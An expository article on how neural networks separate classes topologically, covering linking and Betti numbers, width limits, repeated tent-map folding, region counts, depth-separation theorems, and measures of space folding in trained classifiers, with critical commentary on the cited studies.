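Ren and Lim tested these predictions on 6,000 points scattered around two linked rings. All the networks had width 3, and the researchers trained each design 30 times from different random weights. The table gives the average accuracy on new points, with the best run in brackets:

| Network | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 8 |
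|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.3% (92.8%) | 77.1% (92.5%) | 63.1% (92.6%) |
| GELU | 89.3% (92.9%) | 90.0% (100%) | 91.1% (100%) |
| ReLU with residual connections | 97.5% (100%) | 98.5% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) |

The theorem explains why no ReLU network reached 100%, but it doesn't predict a limit near 93%. That figure depends on how much of the data lies near the tangle and how well training works. The decline in the average ReLU result with depth must also come from training, since the theorem applies equally at every depth. GELU networks can separate the rings, but they average only about 90%, so most runs evidently failed to find a solution.

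In the best run of the ReLU network, the smallest distance between the two classes fell from 0.83 at the input to almost 0 within two layers. In the best runs of the other two designs, the first layer reduced the linking number to 0 while keeping the classes apart, and later layers widened the gap.

### Looking for links in photographs

Ren and Lim then looked for links in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to three, using the directions in which the photographs vary most. Within each class they joined neighbouring points into a network of paths, found closed loops in it, and calculated the linking numbers between loops from different classes. A loop of 58 bird photographs was linked with a loop of 40 deer photographs. They repeated the search 11 times for all 45 pairs of classes, and 27 pairs were linked in more than 70% of the searches.

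They also trained image classifiers in which no layer held more numbers than the input. Without residual connections, the best non-monotone activation function beat the best monotone one by 1.2 percentage points at telling deer from dogs, a pair that was usually linked. For frogs and ships, which were rarely linked, the difference was 0.1 points. Residual connections removed the advantage, as the theory predicts. Classifiers also confused linked pairs more often (a correlation of about 0.48).

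This is weak evidence that the photographs themselves are linked. Two loops can always be pulled apart in four or more dimensions, so loops that are linked in the three-dimensional picture aren't linked in the original 3,072. In a separate check, 20 random projections to three dimensions produced links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for the chosen projection, so flattening the data seems to create links easily. Deer also look more like dogs than frogs look like ships, which could explain the confusion without any topology.

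In another test, GELU's advantage in telling birds from deer was largest near the detected link, at 6.5 percentage points. But only 31 test images were that close, so the gap amounts to about two images. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational and make no claim about links in the full space. The conference's lay summary of *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* is worded much less carefully, describing "tangles hiding in real photos".

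### Counting pieces and holes

The linking number describes how two classes are placed relative to each other. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, instead measured the shape of each class on its own, using Betti numbers. The Betti number β₀ counts a shape's separate pieces, β₁ counts its independent loops, and β₂ counts its enclosed hollows. A disc has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0, while a flat ring has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. A hollow sphere has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0 (any loop on it can shrink to a point) and β₂ = 1.

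They built three data sets with known Betti numbers:

- Nine discs, each filling a hole in a larger disc.
- Nine pairs of linked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class.
- Nine nests, each with a ball inside a hollow shell inside a larger shell. The middle shell belongs to one class, and the ball and outer shell to the other.

They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. To estimate the Betti numbers after each layer, they linked each sampled point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points by the number of links between them. They chose the settings that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input and kept them for every later layer.

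The numbers of pieces and holes in each class fell from layer to layer, usually until the class was a single piece with no holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which sometimes increased them along the way. The loops in the linked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the change happened in the last few layers.

Naitzat and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, including handwritten digits. They first reduced each digit to 50 numbers, then trained networks with ten layers to tell zeros from other digits. The table shows the sum of the three Betti numbers for the zeros:

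| Layer | Tanh | Leaky ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 | 525 |
| 1 | 408 | 340 | 199 |
| 3 | 266 | 108 | 27 |
| 6 | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Leaky ReLU is a version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, here 0.2, and so never merges them.

The figure of 525 depends heavily on how close two points must be to count as connected. At a slightly coarser scale, the total for the handwritten zeros starts at 6, and at the coarsest scale tested it starts at 1, which leaves nothing to simplify. Many of the 525 features may therefore be small gaps between sampled images rather than real features of handwritten zeros.

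The tanh results are also puzzling, because a homeomorphism can't change Betti numbers. In the main experiments on the three artificial data sets, the layers widened the input to 15 neurons and kept that width, so the true Betti numbers couldn't fall before the final narrow layer unless a weight matrix flattened the data. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that rounding is responsible, since a computer stores tanh of a large number as exactly 1. But the measured numbers could also fall because of how they were measured. If a layer squeezes two pieces close enough together, the method counts them as one, even though a later layer could still pull them apart.

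Beshkov found evidence of this problem in ReLU networks. He reproduced the rapid fall in the estimated counts, then calculated the topology based on which inputs the network actually merges. By this measure, the changes happened "much more gradually". Papers such as *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) still use the original approach, so it's worth checking whether a reported fall means that points have merged or only moved closer together.

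A network can sometimes separate classes without simplifying their shapes. Two unlinked rings side by side have the same Betti numbers as two linked rings, but a flat plane can separate the unlinked pair with their holes intact. Linear separation requires a linking number of 0, but not the fall in Betti numbers that these trained networks tended to produce.

### Are real networks wide enough to avoid the problem?

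The impossibility theorems apply only to layers no wider than the input, and layers in modern networks are often much wider. In principle, one extra neuron per layer is enough to avoid this limit. Ren and Lim use an earlier theorem by Hanin and Sellke to show that ReLU networks of width d + 1 can separate any non-overlapping classes in d dimensions, provided the classes are closed and bounded.

In practice, one extra neuron may not be enough, as the figures from an experiment by Ren and Lim suggest. They placed ten pairs of linked three-dimensional spheres in a seven-dimensional space and trained ReLU networks with five layers at different widths, with 15 runs each:

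| Width | 7 | 8 | 14 | 28 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87.9% | 86.7% | 95.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Best run | 93.1% | 93.9% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |

The theoretical obstacle disappears at width 8, but the average was no better there than at width 7. No run reached 100% until width 35, five times the number of inputs. This shows that a solution can exist at a much smaller width than training needs to find it reliably. The result also supports the objection, because a plain ReLU network did almost perfectly once it was wide enough.

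Extra width may help partly because a wide layer doesn't have to flatten its input. In *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, Beshkov and Einevoll (2024) tested single ReLU layers with random weights for regions that they squash into fewer dimensions than the input has. Narrow layers had many such regions, but they became rarer as the layers got wider. A wide layer can instead fold the space into an extra dimension without merging any points. However, the tested layers were untrained, and Beshkov and Einevoll could make wide layers flatten the input by choosing different weights.

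The objection is stronger still for photographs. Two shapes can have a linking number only if their dimensions add up to one less than the dimension of the space, which means 3,071 in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lies on manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. If each class of photographs varies in only a few dozen ways, the classes have ample room to move past one another, and the linking number can't be an obstacle in the input space. Even where links exist, they may reduce accuracy only slightly. With one pair of linked spheres in five dimensions, the best ReLU network of width 5 reached 98.6% accuracy, because only a small share of the data was near where the spheres link. With 50 pairs, the best result fell to 80.2%.

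Ren and Lim also point out that wide models contain narrow parts, such as the projections inside an attention head. Classes that are easy to separate in a wide layer could become tangled when a projection squeezes them into fewer dimensions. But in a standard transformer, a residual connection carries the full-width representation around each attention layer, so later layers don't depend on the narrow path alone. The theorem constrains an autoencoder more, since this kind of network compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. If it narrows to d neurons at its first layer, stays that narrow until its output, and has monotone activation functions and no residual connections, it can't separate classes that are linked within a d-dimensional slice of the input space, however many inputs it has.

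## How repeated folding lets depth produce complicated boundaries

A wide enough ReLU layer can fold its input, and later layers can fold the result again. Each new fold acts on every part of the input space that earlier folds stacked together, so the number of creases can grow very quickly with depth.

### Two kinds of fold

A fold can be one-to-one, creasing a space into an extra dimension while keeping all its points separate, or many-to-one, like |x|, which lays separate parts of the space on top of each other. A ReLU network can turn the first kind into the second by creasing a space and then pressing it flat.

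Take a single input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2)

As x goes from 0 to 1/2, h₂ stays at zero and the point (h₁, h₂) moves along the horizontal axis from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0). After that, both outputs rise and the point moves diagonally to (1, 1/2). The layer has bent the line at x = 1/2, but no points have merged, because h₁ still equals x.

Keup and Helias (2022) argue in *Origami in N dimensions* that networks make classes linearly separable mainly by creasing data into unused dimensions. The crease exposes points that were in the interior. For example, creasing a line segment into a second dimension turns its middle into a corner, which a straight line can separate from both ends.

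Now combine the two neurons with an affine readout:

T(x) = 2h₁ − 4h₂

T(x) equals 0 at x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1/2, and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so its graph looks like a tent. The inputs x and 1 − x get the same value, so 0.3 and 0.7 both go to 0.6. The readout folds one half of the segment onto the other and stretches both to the full length. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, calls T the mirror map. The XOR network uses the same map, since its output is T(s/2), where s is the sum of the inputs.

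ReLU makes only the crease. The merging happens in the affine readout, which flattens the plane onto a line.

### Repeating the fold

A second tent can follow the first without a separate readout layer in between, because the next layer starts with an affine map. Its two neurons compute ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂) and ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1/2). Each repetition therefore adds one layer of two neurons.

T₂(x) denotes T(T(x)), T₃(x) denotes three repetitions, and so on. The first fold stacks the two halves of the segment, so the second layer's crease at 1/2 goes through both halves and appears at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4 in the original input. T₂ therefore rises and falls twice, in four straight pieces. Each piece spans the full range from 0 to 1, so the next layer creases it once, splitting it in two. After L layers there are 2ᴸ pieces.

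With three layers, every output strictly between 0 and 1 comes from eight different inputs. For example, the inputs 0.05, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 all map to 0.4.

A network with one hidden layer can't do this. Each of its neurons adds at most one bend to the output, so N neurons give at most N + 1 pieces:

| Layers of two neurons | Neurons in total | Pieces from repeated tents | Most pieces from one layer of the same neurons |
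|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 21 |

The repeated tent is slightly worse than a single layer until the third repetition. Telgarsky gives the general rule behind the table. If two functions have a and b straight pieces, their sum has at most a + b pieces, but applying one to the output of the other can give as many as ab. Widening a layer sums more functions, while adding a layer applies one function to the output of another.

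Each tent also doubles the slope of the pieces, so after ten layers the output goes from 0 to 1 while the input moves by less than 0.001.

### From one threshold to many boundary points

Suppose the output layer chooses class 1 wherever T₃(x) is above 1/2. This is a single threshold on the final line. To find the decision boundary in the input, we pull the threshold back through one tent at a time:

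1. T equals 1/2 at 1/4 and 3/4.
2. T equals 1/4 at 1/8 and 7/8, and it equals 3/4 at 3/8 and 5/8.
3. Each of these four points again comes from two others, which gives 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and so on up to 15/16.

The boundary consists of eight points, and the class changes at each one. Ten layers would produce 1,024 boundary points. A single layer of 20 neurons could produce at most 21, because each straight piece crosses the threshold at most once.

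The same thing happens to lines on a plane. Suppose each layer uses four neurons to apply the tent to both coordinates of the unit square, and the output layer then makes one straight cut, u + v = 1/2, which slices off the corner of the folded square at (0, 0). With one folding layer, the boundary on the original square slices off all four corners. With two, it also includes a closed diamond in the centre and half a diamond on each side, making 16 line segments in total. A third layer raises this to 64 segments, with nine complete diamonds inside the square.

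Johnson's theorem shows that a ReLU network with two neurons per layer can't produce even one of these closed diamonds, but a network with four per layer can form many separate regions of one class surrounded by another.

Keup and Helias compare this to a theorem that any straight-sided shapes drawn on a sheet of paper can be separated from the rest of the sheet by folding it flat and making one straight cut. They suggest that a higher-dimensional version might explain why ReLU networks can approximate any classification, but they do not prove one. The comparison is also imperfect because paper keeps its lengths when folded, whereas the tent stretches everything by a factor of two.

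### Counting regions in more than one dimension

In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues worked out how far repeated folding can go with any number of inputs. They say that a map identifies two regions if it sends both onto the same region. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) identifies the four quadrants of the plane. Anything later layers do to the one remaining quadrant applies to all four, so if they draw a line across it, mirrored copies of the line appear in each quadrant of the input.

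A layer can fold a coordinate more than once if it has more neurons. Montúfar and colleagues use p neurons whose outputs they add with alternating signs:

ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) − …

The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, −1 between 1 and 2, then 1 again, so the sum zigzags between 0 and 1 and maps p segments of length 1 onto that interval. (The formula in the main text of their paper puts the creases half as far apart, but the proof in the appendix uses the version above.) With p = 2 and the input doubled, this is the tent map. As before, the sum is an affine function of the units' outputs, so the next layer can include it in its own weights and biases.

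For a layer with n₀ inputs and n neurons, the construction gives each input coordinate its own group of p = ⌊n/n₀⌋ neurons (n/n₀ rounded down). The layer then maps pⁿ⁰ cubes onto a single cube. Every hidden layer except the last folds the space in this way, and the last cuts the folded cube into as many pieces as possible.

For a layer of n neurons acting on a plane, the largest possible number of pieces is the number of regions that n lines can make, which is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. With L layers of n neurons and two inputs, the construction therefore gives

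⌊n/2⌋²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ × (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2)

linear regions. This is a lower bound on the maximum, since other weights might do better. For a single hidden layer it is the exact maximum. Here is what the formula gives for 64 neurons:

| Arrangement | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 | 2,081 |
| 2 layers of 32 | 135,424 |
| 4 layers of 16 | 35.9 million |
| 8 layers of 8 | 9.9 billion |
| 16 layers of 4 | 11.8 billion |
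| 32 layers of 2 | 4 |

The last row collapses because the construction needs at least two neurons per input to fold anything, so extra depth helps here only while the layers are that wide.

Both networks have 64 neurons, but with one output, the four layers of 16 have 881 weights and biases, while the single layer has 257. A single layer with 881 weights and biases would have 220 neurons and at most 24,311 regions, which is still far fewer than the deep network can produce.

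However, a network with 881 adjustable numbers can't behave independently in each of 35.9 million regions. Most of the regions are copies of one another. Montúfar and colleagues call this an "intrinsic rigidity" and suggest that it may help deep networks handle new data. This seems plausible if the data has repeated or symmetrical structure, but counting regions doesn't show whether it has such structure.

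### A task that shallow networks cannot do

Having more regions doesn't by itself prove that a deep network can do something useful that a shallow one can't. Telgarsky demonstrated this advantage with a classification task. The task has n = 2ᵏ points equally spaced along a line, starting at 0 and stopping one step short of 1, with classes that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The k-fold tent map sends every point of class 0 to 0 and every point of class 1 to 1, so a network with k hidden layers of two neurons each can classify every point correctly.

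A simple count shows that a shallow network must make many:

1. Suppose that the network's output has t straight pieces. It can cross the threshold only about twice per piece at most, so it divides the line into no more than 2t stretches, each with a single predicted class.
2. Stretches with one or two points contain at most 4t points altogether. The other n − 4t points or more are in stretches of at least three.
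3. The true classes alternate, so the network gets at least a third of the points in each of these longer stretches wrong.

The error rate is therefore at least (n − 4t)/(3n). For k = 20, a network with 40 neurons in 20 layers classifies all 1,048,576 points correctly. A network with one hidden layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong unless it has 131,072 neurons or more. For shallow networks with several layers, Telgarsky shows that l layers of m neurons produce at most (2m)ˡ pieces. The number of layers is in the exponent, so extra depth can raise this limit much faster than extra width.

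*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to any number of inputs and to other kinds of network, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deep network needs only about L² layers when the shallow one has L.

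*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proves that one extra layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs. For every fixed depth, Safran constructs functions of d inputs that a network one layer deeper can compute with a width of about d⁴. The shallower network needs a width exponential in d even to approximate them.

These functions are unusual, though, because they rely on extreme scales. Telgarsky's zigzag has a slope of 2ᵏ. Safran's functions slope gently, but his data lies exponentially far from the origin, and bringing it closer would make the functions just as steep. Safran leaves open whether the same gap exists at every depth without such scales. He explains that a sufficiently well-behaved example could settle long-standing problems about logic circuits, so an answer may be a long way off.

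Telgarsky also proved a limit on what depth can do. If a large enough set of points is labelled at random, a network of a given size will almost certainly misclassify at least about a quarter of them, whatever its weights. So although deep networks can produce some very complicated labellings, they can produce only a small share of all the possible ones.

### Building a smooth curve from tents

Few people need a function that zigzags a thousand times, but adding zigzags of different sizes can give a smooth curve. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a construction by Yarotsky that approximates x² between 0 and 1:

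x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − T₃(x)/64 − …

The first term is a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is too high in the middle. Subtracting T(x)/4 corrects it at x = 1/2, and subtracting T₂(x)/16 corrects it at 1/4 and 3/4. Each further term doubles the number of pieces and divides the largest error by four.

Ten layers of at most five neurons each can approximate x² with a largest error of about 0.00000024. One layer of 50 neurons has at most 51 straight pieces. A straight piece of width w misses x² by at least w²/8 somewhere, so this network's largest error is at least about 0.00005, roughly 200 times that of the ten-layer network. Researchers use the approximation of x² to build multiplication, since xy can be written in terms of the squares of x, y and x + y, and then use multiplication to build more complicated functions.

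### The border at Baarle-Hertog

Stephen Welch's video *Why Deep Learning Works Unreasonably Well* (Welch Labs, 2025) compares wide and deep networks using the border of Baarle-Hertog, a Belgian municipality. The municipality consists of scattered pieces of land surrounded by the Netherlands, some of which have Dutch land inside them. Each network takes the two coordinates of a point on the map and predicts which country the point is in.

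Welch first trains networks with a single hidden layer, making it wider each time. The learned border gets closer to the real one, but even with 100,000 neurons it misses a couple of parts of the town. He then trains a network with four hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it captures every part. This network has 130 neurons, including the two output neurons, and 3,330 weights and biases, compared with 500,002 for the 100,000-neuron network.

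The formulas above give no reason to think that the wide network had too few linear regions. A layer of 100,000 neurons can divide the map into 5.0 billion regions. The guaranteed figure for four layers of 32 is 8.9 billion, which is less than twice as many. Both are far more than are needed to draw a border.

The shapes of the creases may matter more. In a single hidden layer, every crease is a straight line across the whole map, so a crease that helps in one place also affects the output elsewhere. In a later layer, a neuron's crease can bend wherever it meets an earlier one. Welch shows a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, in which one second-layer neuron makes three separate creases at different angles.

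Training may also be a cause. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. But the theorem doesn't give the width needed for a particular border or a way to find the weights. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026), a survey of such results, also treats what networks can represent separately from what training finds.

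Welch shows how a small network can get stuck. From one random start, training moves the creases until the whole town lies where the neurons output zero. The neurons then stop learning, leaving the network with a straight border, although another start leads to a much better one. He doubts that the 100,000-neuron network is stuck in quite the same way. He tried several training settings for the wide networks and says he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one that worked. The video is therefore good evidence that depth made this border easier to learn with the methods he tried, but not that a wide network can't learn it.

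Welch gives a theoretical maximum of 16 regions for two hidden layers of two neurons and finds 10 in the trained network, but the true maximum is 11. The first layer divides the map into four regions, and ReLU flattens two of them onto lines and one onto a point. The second layer can then divide the unflattened region into at most four and each of the two on lines into at most three, but it can't divide the one on a point. The trained network is close to the limit here, although Welch rightly warns that such limits are usually far above what trained networks produce.

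When he says neurons fold the map, he means that ReLU bends the graph of each neuron's output. This crease doesn't show that the trained network lays separate parts of the town on top of each other. To find out whether it does, we would have to check which places share a hidden representation.

### Hand-chosen weights

Montúfar, Telgarsky and Yarotsky all chose their weights by hand. Their results prove that certain networks exist, but not that training would find them, and there are good reasons to doubt that it usually would.

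The tent doubles the number of pieces only if each layer's output crosses the next layer's crease. If we halve the readout weights from 2 and −4 to 1 and −2, the tent peaks at 1/2, so its output never gets past the next layer's crease. The network then has two pieces however many layers we add.

Smaller changes can also remove most of a repeated-tent network's regions, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change can't remove any regions, because each region has some volume. The two findings are consistent because the safe amount of change can be tiny, in which case random noise is unlikely to stay within it. Hanin and Rolnick also proved that, with the usual random starting weights, the average number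 of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

One response is to force the network to fold. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, made each layer compute a tent. In the first stage of training, only the position of each tent's peak could move, which guaranteed 2ᵈ pieces from d layers. In the second stage, they trained all the weights freely. On convex curves with one input, networks with five layers of four neurons reached errors several orders of magnitude lower than the same networks did from ordinary random starts. Ordinary training evidently misses much better fits that small networks can represent, at least on curves that suit the tent construction. Milkert and colleagues describe their extension to several inputs and to non-convex functions as preliminary.

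However, *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can exploit depth when learning certain functions built up in stages. A three-layer network trained one layer at a time first learns the few directions in the input that matter, then the features computed from them, and finally the output. The advantage comes from reducing the number of dimensions at each stage rather than from doubling the number of folds.

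## Measuring whether trained networks fold their inputs

The tent networks fold their inputs because people chose weights that make them. To find out whether training also produces folds, we need a test that works on networks too large to draw. Researchers have tried counting how often neurons switch on and off along a line, and looking for neurons whose responses have the shape that a useful fold should produce.

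### Counting switches along a straight line

An input's activation pattern is a string of zeros and ones that records which of the network's hidden ReLU neurons are off and which are on. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of places where they differ. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, use these to define a space folding measure for any two inputs:

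1. Walk in a straight line from one input to the other, and record the activation pattern at many points along the way.
2. Find the greatest Hamming distance between the starting pattern and any later one.
3. Add up the Hamming distances between successive patterns to get the total distance travelled.
4. Calculate 1 − (greatest distance from the start) / (total distance travelled).

Suppose a network has three hidden neurons and the patterns along the line are 000, 111 and 001. The first step changes three neurons and the second changes two, so the total distance is 5. The greatest distance from the start is 3, at 111, so the measure is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. In the other direction, the walk starts at 001. The total is still 5, but the greatest distance from the start is 2, at 111, so the measure is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

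The total distance counts every switch by every neuron. If no neuron switches more than once, each switch takes the pattern further from where it started, so the two distances are equal and the measure is 0. If a neuron switches and later switches back, the total goes up by two but the pattern ends up no further from where it started. The measure is therefore above 0 exactly when at least one neuron switches more than once.

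This is why a network with one hidden layer always scores 0. Each of its neurons switches at a straight line or hyperplane, which a straight path can cross only once. A neuron in the second layer can switch more than once, because the first layer may have bent the path. A network can score 0 on every path and still separate the classes, as the XOR network does with its one hidden layer.

The repeated tent map shows how the measure behaves when we know how much folding there is. With three tent layers, only one neuron per layer switches between x = 0 and x = 1, apart from at isolated points. As x increases, these three neurons go through the patterns 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100. They switch seven times in total, but no pattern differs from the first in more than three neurons, so the measure is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. It is 0.33 for two tent layers and 0.99 for ten.

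The same example shows that a line between two inputs can cross more linear regions than the network has neurons, since the three-layer tent network has 6 neurons and 8 regions. Lewandowski and colleagues claim otherwise when discussing how many points to sample. They reason that two activation patterns can't differ in more places than there are neurons. This limits the difference between the two ends of the line, but not the number of switches along the way, because neurons can switch back, which is what the measure detects.

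Trained networks can break the limit too. In the first stage of training, the five-layer networks of Milkert and colleagues have 20 neurons but 32 regions along a line. The claim better describes networks trained in the ordinary way. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through images of handwritten digits and found roughly one per neuron, before and during training. Sampling at equally spaced points can miss narrow regions and therefore folds, but it can't create a false fold, because a neuron that switches only once will never appear to switch twice.

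### Folding in digit classifiers

Lewandowski and colleagues applied the measure to networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had 60 hidden neurons, split equally among 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 10 layers. The researchers measured about a million paths for each of 100 pairs of digit classes and took medians over the paths that showed folding. These medians rose with depth (correlation 0.987).

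This correlation comes from one set of random starting weights per design, so it is based on at most six networks. Lewandowski and colleagues tried five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training). Only two gave the accuracy they wanted, and they report the correlation for the better one. Even with that seed, accuracy was above 95% in networks with up to five layers but only around 85% with ten.

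Some of the increase in folding with depth may also come from how the neurons are divided among layers. First-layer neurons can never switch back, and they make up half of the neurons in the two-layer network but only a tenth in the ten-layer one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because networks that trained badly had much lower folding values.

They then trained networks ten times as wide. The folding values hardly changed, but the share of paths with any folding rose sharply:

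| Layers | Share of folded paths, 60 neurons | Share of folded paths, 600 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

We should expect a large change like this from the number of neurons alone. A path counts as folded if even one neuron switches twice. In the small two-layer network, 65% of paths have no such neuron. If the wide network behaved like ten independent copies of the small one, about 1% of its paths (0.65¹⁰) would have no such neuron, so 99% would be folded. The same calculation for three layers gives 99.7%. The observed shares are slightly lower, so there is no sign that individual neurons switch back more often in wider networks.

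For comparison, Lewandowski and colleagues also measured CantorNet, a network they had designed by hand so that its decision boundary repeats a zigzag at smaller and smaller scales. One path across it scored about 0.7 after two repetitions, and CantorNet's values can approach 0.8. The accurate digit classifiers had much lower values. Training therefore produces neurons that switch back and forth, but much less often than in a network built for the purpose.

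### Other activation functions, photographs and altered digits

Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks*, extended the measure to other activation functions by counting a neuron as on if its output is above 0. This works for tanh, whose output changes sign when its input does. It doesn't work for the sigmoid function, which they give as an example. A sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so every neuron would be on for every input and the formula would divide zero by zero. One could fix this by checking whether the neuron's value is above 0 before the activation function is applied. The networks in their experiments all use ReLU, so they report no results for other functions.

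They also measured folding while training a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The network reached about 50% accuracy on images held back from training. Folding was lowest before training and rose steadily along with accuracy over 100 passes through the data. This fits the finding that badly trained digit classifiers fold less. However, many other things, such as the size of the weights, also change steadily during training and would correlate with accuracy in the same way.

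In well-trained networks, they found more folding between images of the same class than between images of different classes. In less accurate networks, folding within classes was similar or lower. They conjecture that a network has to fold each class into a more compact shape to classify the training data perfectly. The measure detects whether neurons switched back somewhere between two images, but not whether the images ended up close together, so it can't confirm the conjecture by itself.

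Another experiment used adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The researchers split a path in two and compared the folding of the whole path with the sum for its parts. For example, extending the earlier path to 000, 111, 001, 100 gives a score of 4/7 for the whole. The first step scores 0 and the rest scores 1/2, so the difference is 1/14. On paths between the digits 5 and 7, this difference was consistently larger when both images were unaltered. This held for both methods used to alter images. The experiment covers one pair of digits, and Lewandowski and colleagues call it preliminary. Altered images may well have unusual activation patterns, but we can't tell from that whether folding makes a network easier to fool.

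They also suggest averaging the forward and backward scores to get a distance between inputs, which could help group similar images. A distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The average violates this for the three-tent network. The score is 0 between the inputs 0.1 and 0.2, 1/2 between 0.2 and 0.9, and 4/7 between 0.1 and 0.9, in both directions. Their proof that the average satisfies the inequality must therefore contain a mistake.

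### Folding into spare dimensions

Keup and Helias ask instead how a layer can make classes linearly separable at all. They compare a ReLU neuron to a hammer that makes a flat dent in the data. To reach a point in the middle, the hammer has to push in everything further out in the same direction, which squashes points together. If the layer has more neurons than the data has dimensions, the hammer can strike partly from a direction in which the data has no thickness. This folds the data without merging any points, and a flat boundary can then cut off the crease.

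Keup and Helias's main example is a version of the disc-and-ring problem, which they call the "2d-egg". A network with one hidden layer of three neurons classified 100% of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer class correctly. It misclassified some of the outer class because three neurons produce a boundary shaped like a rounded triangle. Each extra neuron would bring the boundary closer to a circle. They say that N + 1 neurons in one layer are enough for an approximate solution in N dimensions.

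The three-neuron layer can't be one-to-one on the whole plane, though. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many neurons as inputs to keep every pair of inputs apart. If the layer has no biases, any neuron that is on at a point x is off at the opposite point, −x. To avoid flattening the space near each point, the layer needs at least as many active neurons there as it has inputs, and the two points can't share neurons. The paper illustrates a three-neuron layer that keeps three wedges of the plane intact and squeezes the three wedges between them onto the axes. The disc network must also flatten some part of the plane, although that part may contain little or no data.

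Keup and Helias found two other ways to separate classes, neither of which needs spare dimensions:

- **Shear.** Each layer shaves a slice off the outer class and pushes it to one side. They built a network with seven layers of two neurons that deals with the disc in this way. By Johnson's theorem, such a narrow network can't close its boundary completely, so the cut has to leave a gap somewhere. In three dimensions, the cut would have to spiral around the inner class, like peeling an orange, and would take many more layers.
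- **Flattening.** A neuron can straighten a corner in the boundary by squashing one of its sides. Repeating this can straighten a boundary shaped like half a circle, but not a complete circle.

They conclude that both play only a small role in real networks, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous calculation to back this up, because it would require assumptions about what realistic data looks like.

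### A network trained on poker hands

To test the idea on a harder task, Keup and Helias trained networks to classify poker hands. The input is ten numbers, giving the suit and rank of five cards, and there are ten classes, from "nothing" to "royal flush". The networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. A linear classifier does barely better than chance on this task, so almost all of a network's improvement over chance has to come from its hidden layers. The network they analysed most closely classified every training example correctly in all classes except the flush, the straight flush and the royal flush.

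The first hidden layer has more than enough neurons to fold its input without merging points. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, studied large layers with random weights and no biases. Such a layer is almost certainly one-to-one if its ratio of neurons to inputs is above a certain threshold, and almost certainly not if it is below. Xie proved that the threshold is at least 4 and less than 7, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7. The first poker layer has 10 neurons per input, which is above the threshold. The second has only 1 per input, so it can't be one-to-one everywhere, but it only needs to be one-to-one on the first layer's outputs. Xie's result is a rough guide at best, because training changes the weights.

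Keup and Helias first plotted the hidden representations along the three directions in which these varied most. They could see little in the plots, so they instead worked out what a useful fold should do to an individual neuron.

Suppose a neuron's crease passes through the inner class, with parts of the outer class on both sides. Before ReLU, the neuron's value will be close to zero for the inner class. For the outer class, it will be strongly negative on one side of the crease and strongly positive on the other. A histogram of its values for the outer class should therefore have two peaks with a dip near zero.

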